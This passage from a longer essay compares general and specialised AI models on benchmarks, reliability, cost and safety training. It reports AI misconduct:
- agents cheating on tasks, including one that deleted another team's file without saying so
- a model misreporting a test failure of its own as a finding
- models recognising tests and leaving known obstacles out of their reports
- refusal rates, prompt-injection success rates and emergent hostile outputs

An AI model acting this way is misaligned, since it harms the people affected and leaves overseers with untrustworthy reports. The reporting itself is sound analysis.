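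Specialised systems have since returned to the top of the IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the 2026 contest that scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The team had developed the method on two of NVIDIA's general models, one small and one large, using worked solutions generated by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives their results on earlier contest problems when each model had a single attempt.

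| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before specialising | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Small, after specialising | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Large, before specialising | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Large, after specialising | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (general) | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 5.2 (general) | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Specialising made the small model nearly as good at contest programming as the unspecialised large one, which uses about 18 times as many parameters for each word. Anyone who only needs contest programs can therefore get similar results with much less computation. Specialising improved the large model much less, perhaps because it could already do most of what the examples taught. But the two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the large model was trained on fewer than half as many examples, went through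 them once instead of three times, and had no subsequent reinforcement learning on programming.

On a single attempt, GLM 5.2 still beat both specialists in every contest. The specialists did much better when they could submit programs, see their scores and try again. After five rounds, the larger one scored 502 out of 600 on the 2025 IOI problems, up from 304 on a single attempt. Ficek and colleagues report no results with retries for GLM 5.2, so it's unclear which would win with equal chances to retry. All three tests are programming contests, so they don't show whether specialising made the models worse at anything else.

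### Medicine

Medical studies come closer to a controlled test, because several compare a medical model with the general model it was made from. *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning helped on most of its datasets. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested models on critical appraisal of biomedical research articles, and compared each medical model with its general counterpart by counting the questions that only one of them got right. Only one pair differed significantly, and in several pairs the general model scored higher. The two studies may have reached different results because their tasks differed, since finding the flaws in a study depends on general reasoning at least as much as on medical knowledge.

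Medical models do less well against newer or larger general models. In *Medmarks*, the newer general model Qwen3 30B-A3B narrowly beat one of the medical models on one set of questions, with an average win rate of 0.559 against 0.552. The medical model was still clearly ahead on open-ended questions, by 0.476 to 0.413.

*LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general models consistently outperformed medical ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well above the best medical model's score. However, the medical models were strong for their size. MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both scores are very low.

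In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising US physicians compared answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. They rated a specialised tool, OE, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness, completeness, sourcing and ease of checking. An earlier study had found general models ahead of OE on several similar measures.

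I suspect the disagreement comes partly from what counts as the specialist. A clinical tool is a whole product, and the quality of its sources depends on which documents it can search as well as on the model that writes the answer. A doctor choosing a tool cares about the whole product, but its success isn't evidence that the model inside benefits from being narrow. The study was also designed to match the needs of people who already use such a platform, which may have favoured the tool.

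### A specialist with no special training

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's series of models for biology, shows how quickly the comparison between specialised and general models can change. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that the first version, released in April 2026 and tuned for scientific work, scored 0.751 on a bioinformatics test where the general GPT-5.4 scored 0.732. It also beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in another test. By June, an updated version led the general GPT-5.5 on LifeSciBench, a test that OpenAI had built, according to Buntz's *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (2026). Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) adds that it used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on genomics tasks.

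In October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 with no biology training of its own. It has exactly the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main general model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It easily beat the specialist that it replaced:

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% |
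| Genomic data analysis | 16.7% | 37.7% |
| Tasks from working scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% |

The new version, GPT-Rosalind-6, differs from GPT-6 Astra in which questions it answers and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. With refusals counted as failures, GPT-6 Astra got 63.3% right and GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3%. GPT-6 Astra's extra refusals are enough to account for the gap.

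So GPT-6 Astra's generality does put it at a disadvantage here, because a model that serves the public has to refuse questions that a vetted laboratory may ask. OpenAI could remove most of this disadvantage by changing a rule, because the disadvantage doesn't come from the model's biology competing with its other skills for space in the parameters.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics during 2026. If general models did this, they reached the top of a very demanding field while keeping their other skills. One of the proofs clearly came from a general model. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) states that the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no added system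 for searching through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a model trained for general reasoning.

The later proofs are harder to classify. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, which says the company noticed a jump in the model's performance and set it to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Agents running the model had the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. At least the translation was done by a general model, the same one OpenAI offers to biologists.

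In October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with full or partial results out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed, spread over most areas of mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits "an internal frontier model" and doesn't say whether the model had special training.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has given some indirect evidence that its models improved at mathematics because of a general advance. Pachocki tracks how well each model predicts text it has not seen, on a scale where lower is better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the company moved to a model that scored about 0.76. The test text came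 from OpenAI's own computer code, so the score doesn't directly measure mathematical ability. But a low score doesn't rule out special training later, because teaching a model to reason at length improves its abilities without changing this measure.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude, the company's general model, in 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof. Because Claude worked with an expert, the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises a different doubt, that the ability behind such proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and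 programming. If so, a general model could excel at mathematics without that ability improving its performance on unrelated tasks, such as planning an event.

### Where specialists keep an advantage

Some specialised AI systems do jobs that there is little reason to give to a language model. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and a public database holds more than 200 million of its predictions. Financial Express' *What is OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind and how it differs from Google DeepMind AlphaFold* explains that GPT-Rosalind builds on AlphaFold's results and doesn't compete with it at predicting structures.

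Stockfish, a free chess engine, examines millions of positions per second on an ordinary laptop. A language model has to write out its reasoning a word or so at a time, so even one that played equally well would use far more computation on each move. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single machine, and it beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures in its main test. Because that forecast came from a simulation rather than a general AI model, the result is evidence that a narrow network can be very good but doesn't show that a broad one would be worse.

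These jobs have a fixed form of input and output, plenty of data and a clear measure of success, and they don't require understanding unusual requests. An engineer can therefore leave out everything the job doesn't need, much as the builders of the Ranger robot left out its knees.

### Why scores rise together

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. If skills competed strongly for space inside a model, one might expect the models that are best at programming to be poor at something else. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

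In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that best account for the differences between models. The first accounted for about half the variance and had only positive weights, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second was much weaker and only borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if they were good at using computers and completing long tasks but worse at interpreting video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so a colleague of the author called the pattern "Claude".

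Such correlations describe how models differ from one another, not how many tasks each can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes this point about general intelligence in psychology, which describes how strongly abilities correlate rather than how many there are. A hundred models could each handle a thousand tasks and still show no correlation between their scores on different tasks, if each model were best at different ones.

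The correlation also does not show that skills help one another. Unequal food supplies can hide the trade-off birds make between producing eggs and maintaining their bodies, and unequal training budgets can hide trade-offs between an AI model's skills. Suppose two companies divide their training between programming and mathematics, and each unit of budget adds one point in either subject. Company A always puts 60% into programming, and company B always puts 60% into mathematics. Their budgets double every year, so each company's scores in both subjects rise together.

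| Year | Budget | A: programming | A: mathematics | B: programming | B: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Across all six models, the rank correlation between programming and mathematics is 0.83, even though in these invented numbers nothing transfers from one skill to the other and every point gained in programming takes a point away from mathematics. The sum of the two scores accounts for 85% of the variance, and the difference between them for the other 15%. That difference is positive for every model from A and negative for every model from B. If companies divide their efforts differently, a weak second pattern should therefore separate them.

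Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and scores rise together because customers want all the skills. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries as somewhat stronger evidence. But general training has also produced a proof in geometry and made a contest-programming model better at fixing real software, which points towards the deep world. The real world is probably a mixture of the two.

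The weakness in mathematics also didn't last. The Claude models at the top of the list dated from 2024 and 2025, and in November 2026 Alpöge used a later one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A trade-off between mathematics and other abilities could still exist within each model, because a larger budget would let Anthropic improve mathematics without giving up anything else.

Epoch AI warns that release dates affect its correlations. One benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank those in much the same order. When a benchmark covers only recent models, its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other tests. In the table above, the correlation within any single year is −1. Comparing models with equal training budgets would remove this problem, but companies rarely publish those budgets.

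Another check would be to test models on a task too unusual for any developer to have prepared for. In the deep world, scores on it should rise along with scores on other tasks. Epoch AI notes that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data and so can't tell which tasks are unusual.

### General models with specialised parts

A network can reduce the competition between skills by not using all its parameters at once. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a number of smaller networks, called experts, and a *router* that chooses a few of them for each piece of text. If the router chooses experts i and j for an input x, the output is

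gᵢEᵢ(x) + gⱼEⱼ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The other experts do nothing for that piece of text. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so nobody has to decide in advance what each expert is for.

Both NVIDIA models that Ficek and colleagues specialised work this way. The small one uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and the large one uses 55 billion of its 550 billion. Idle experts require no computation, but they still take up memory. At one byte per parameter, the large model needs 550 gigabytes, nearly all the fast memory of two Rubin chips.

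The division of labour between experts in a mixture-of-experts model is usually less tidy than that between a chemist and a lawyer. When the French company Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between the subject of a text and the experts that the router chose. Grammar seemed to matter more. A mixture of experts is therefore a way to give one general model more capacity, and has little in common with a set of separate services.

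Tools come closer to such a portfolio. Together with the first GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI released a free plugin that connects a model to more than 50 databases and scientific tools, including AlphaFold. According to The Decoder, the plugin also works with the company's standard models. The general model chooses the query, sends the sequence to AlphaFold and interprets the result. It has to select AlphaFold for the right tasks, but it doesn't need any parameters for predicting protein shapes.

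*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in medicine. Its system combines general language models with specialist models that each analyse one kind of medical data. On three clinical tasks, the combination did significantly better than either type of model alone. The hard part is deciding what to do when the general model and a specialist disagree. The system checks for conflicts when it combines the evidence, and if the uncertainty is too high, it requests a doctor's input.

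## AI systems judged on many requirements at once

A general model can match specialists in one subject after another and still do a job badly, because most jobs have several requirements at once. A legal memo, for example, has to be accurate, complete, correctly formatted and on time. Suppose a job has ten requirements and an AI system meets each of them 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, it meets all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To meet all ten 95% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

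The system's average score is 95% no matter how the failures are spread across jobs, but the share of jobs with no failures depends heavily on that spread.

| How failures are spread | Jobs that meet all ten requirements |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same job | 50% |
| Independently | 60% |
| In 3% of jobs everything fails, and the rest are independent | 79% |
| All ten requirements always fail together | 95% |

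Correlated failures make it more likely that a system will meet every requirement at once, but less likely that a second try, or a second system, will catch the first one's mistakes.

### Trying again

*EarthRecord* (2026) used satellite images spanning four decades to test AI agents on how land has changed. Each model answered 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly 89% of the time. If it had had an 89% chance of being right on every question, it would have got about 158 questions right all three times and almost none wrong all three times. It actually got 193 right all three times and 20 wrong all three times, so its errors were concentrated in a few questions.

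*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this with *outcome consistency*. If p is the share of runs in which a model gets a task right, outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task the model always or never gets right contributes 1, and one it gets right half the time contributes 0. The last column shows the result of this formula for three of the models.

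| Model | Correct answers | Right all three times | Mixed | Wrong all three times | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 193 | 13 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31% | 44 | 53 | 129 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 42 | 100 | 84 | 0.61 |

Qwen is more consistent than Luna mostly because it keeps failing the same questions, so consistency means little without accuracy. Luna could gain more than Opus from repeated attempts. If someone could pick out a right answer whenever at least one of the three attempts was right, Luna's score would rise from 40% to 63% and Opus's from 89% to 91%.

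Switching to another company's model may not help much either. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with those of people in published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments. Using one to check the other would share some of the weakness of Ariane 5's backup computer, which ran the same faulty code as the main one.

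Models make mistakes even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant correctly on repeated tries. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all four variants right only 78% of the time even with just two tries at each, so these errors cluster too.

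About 73% of the wrong answers were on visual questions, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five older models had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. This also makes newer models look better by comparison, because the questions weren't chosen for being hard for them. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over six months, but some of that progress may come from how the questions were selected.

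### Real tasks at a research group

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's work, and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that every output would still have been rejected or revised. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

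Epoch tested newer versions in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A model can have a high average score and still rarely meet every criterion. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all of them in only 2% of cases.

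The test has few tasks, all from one employer, so the 17-point gap could easily be smaller or larger elsewhere. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful but makes it more likely that no model passes any task.

The Remote Labor Index uses a similar all-or-nothing standard for freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better software around the models accounts for part of the increase.

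### Cheating on tasks

An agent can also produce an acceptable result by unacceptable means. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

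GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than Fable 5.2, but the quality of its work at Epoch was lower.

An agent that cheats in only 0.8% of runs still has a 55% chance of cheating at least once over 100 independent tasks, if the tasks offer as much temptation as Gray Swan's scenarios.

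The true rates may also be higher than the tests suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave better than it would in real use. Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

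### Robustness and accuracy in neural networks

An attacker can make an ordinary neural network misclassify an image by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Training on altered images makes a network more robust but usually less accurate on unaltered ones. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed an example in which this trade-off is unavoidable.

In one version of it, every item belongs to class +1 or class −1. A strong feature equals the item's class 95% of the time and is the opposite otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in class +1 and −0.03 in class −1, and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of that average gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

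Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.06. This is enough to move the weak features from around 0.03 to around −0.03, so a classifier that averages them is wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't flip the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do well on both counts with this data. If it is wrong on a fraction δ of unaltered items, it can be right on at most a fraction

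(0.95/0.05) × δ = 19δ

of items under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

This trade-off is unavoidable only for data in which the attacker can make one class's weak features look like the other's. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues checked whether common image collections are like this. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers in these studies can usually change each value by only 0.031, which is too little to make two such images identical. A classifier that is both accurate and robust must therefore exist for those pictures. Finding it may still be hard, because Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an ordinary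 one.

Later results suggest that much of the conflict between accuracy and robustness arose because earlier networks fell short of what was possible on both. A well-known robust network from 2018, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, scored 87% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 44% under a standard set of attacks. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 94% and 74%, using far more computing and many artificially generated training images. If such resources were out of reach in 2018, the improvement was instead a change in what was possible. Ordinary networks still score about 99% on unaltered pictures, so robustness still comes with some loss of accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robustness would level off near 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that people misread it too.

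By 2026, much of the concern was about attacks on language models, such as instructions hidden in the material that an agent reads. According to Fakti.bg, attacks with hidden instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Argon is also among the most capable models on Epoch's index, so a highly capable model need not be easy to attack. But an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 2.3% chance of success, would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

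### Cost and energy

AI agents also often have slack in their running costs. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues compared agents on a programming test and found that some cost almost 100 times as much as others with similar accuracy. Running a model again when its program failed the supplied tests did as well as much more complicated designs.

The most capable AI systems are improving quickly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a test of long professional tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, a model about two months old, at less than a third of the cost. On a programming benchmark, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task.

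OpenAI also claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on the professional test, at about 5% of the cost. However, Fable ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Astra at a lower setting. The last few points on a benchmark are often the most expensive, so much of the cost difference may come from these settings. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that Fable leads another index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals one setting lower. Even so, he finds that OpenAI's new models reach most scores much more cheaply.

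Prices per token can mislead too. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the same main prices for both models, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. But GPT-6 Astra wrote fewer tokens. On one set of tests, it cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

Companies publish less about energy. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds. This figure includes idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling; the active AI chips alone used 0.10 watt-hours. Google also said that energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. But the median doesn't show how much energy the longest requests use, and an agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task. A thousand calls at the median would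 use 240 watt-hours.

### Choosing between two models

TRT Haber also describes how the choice of tests changed the ranking of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in a week, adding new tests and dropping one that had become too easy. Fable's lead shrank from 66–61 to 57–55, and then the two models tied at 53. In Journal du Net's comparison, Astra leads on five of the nine benchmarks and Fable on the other four.

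A buyer therefore needs its own requirements. Suppose a firm wants market briefings and tries both models on past assignments. In this invented trial, 60% of Fable's briefings are acceptable and 52% of Astra's are. An employee repairs the rest, at H dollars each. Using the measured costs per task, the expected cost of a finished briefing is

Fable 5.1: 7.63 + 0.40H

GPT-6 Astra: 3.26 + 0.48H.

Astra and Fable cost the same overall when the cost of a repair, H, is about $55. Astra is cheaper if a repair costs $30 ($17.66 against $19.63), and Fable is cheaper if it costs $100 ($47.63 against $51.26). Both models need the same checking, so its cost doesn't affect the choice.

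The firm also needs a big enough trial. With 50 briefings from each model, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 10 points, which is larger than the 8-point difference. The firm would need about 300 from each for the difference to be twice its standard error, although fewer may be enough if both models are given the same assignments.

Some failures are too serious to average with other results. An invented source that reaches a client may do more harm than dozens of clumsy briefings, so the firm might reject any model that invents sources more than once in 1,000 briefings before comparing the costs of the rest. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark that applies this kind of constraint, giving zero on its main measure to any work with a serious factual error.

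### Keeping an AI system working

Changing one skill in a neural network usually affects others, because many skills share the same parameters. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up this problem for machine learning as "changing anything changes everything". By contrast, a mechanic can change a car's tyre without affecting its brakes.

In an extreme case from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then answered about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code with harmful or hostile remarks, including that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers.

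The easiest updates don't change the model's parameters. A company that keeps its prices in a database can correct one price without changing the model. Editing the written instructions is almost as easy, though it can affect every task that uses them. Retraining takes more work because engineers have to retest skills they never meant to change.

Replacing the model can change how a system performs on every requirement at once. If an old model is right in 90% of cases, a new one is right in 93%, and their errors are independent, then 6.3% of all cases worked before and now fail. Users may notice these new failures more than the 9.3% of cases that failed before and now work, especially if they had learned where the old model went wrong. Both percentages are lower if the two models tend to fail on the same cases.

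The surrounding software may also need changes. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's advice that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, and that deleting some of them may improve results. Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it on the US government's orders, so businesses that had already switched needed another model ready. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep the same version indefinitely, but it must do the maintenance itself.

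Software has a big advantage over aircraft and organisms because an operator can restore an exact copy of an earlier version within minutes. Finding the fault can take much longer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the time to detect a fault as well as the time to repair it, and checking whether going back to an old version works without causing new problems. For example, if a system handles 1,000 invoices a day and an update makes it misread 2% of them, it will misread 200 invoices if nobody notices for ten days. Restoring the old version within an hour of finding the fault prevents further mistakes from the update but doesn't correct those 200.

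### What safety training costs

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and behave honestly, and people call any resulting loss of ability an *alignment tax*. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback and found that it got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of the original training text into this training removed most of the loss, which suggests that much of it was avoidable. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a set of exams in 2023, and the model averaged 73.7% before this kind of training and 74.0% afterwards, but its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right.

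Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that safety training made open reasoning models worse at reasoning. Training on examples with short, immediate refusals reduced reasoning performance much more than training on examples that included reasoning before the refusal.

Refusals can also reduce a model's usefulness without changing its underlying ability, as the comparison of GPT-Rosalind-6 with GPT-6 Astra showed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Approved organisations can apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research.

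Safeguards burden harmless users because harmful requests are rare. If 10 requests in 10,000 are dangerous, a filter that blocks 9 of them and 1% of the harmless ones will block about 100 harmless requests. Making the same filter stricter blocks more of both. A more accurate filter, or a separate service for approved users, can let more harmless requests through without letting through more dangerous ones.

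It is hard for outsiders to measure how much performance the newest models lose through safety training, because companies rarely publish scores for the same model before and after it.

### Which requirements improve together

Successive models from one company give some evidence about trade-offs, though growing budgets can hide them here too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming benchmark, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 also costs less per token and is up to 30% faster.

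Accuracy, speed and cost therefore often improve together from one version to the next. Other requirements do not always improve with them. In the system card that Zvi quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI also made them refuse more carefully after finding they had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. Zvi adds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what users want, and that most of the feedback he saw was negative.

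One plausible reason is that benchmarks measure accuracy and cost well, so developers can tell immediately when either gets worse. It is harder to score whether an agent understood a vague request or reported everything that went wrong. Burden and colleagues made the same point about agility in robots.

Within one finished model, accuracy and cost usually conflict. A user who chooses more reasoning effort generally gets better answers to hard text questions, but waits longer and pays for more tokens. On the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, the same extra cost would bring a much smaller gain.
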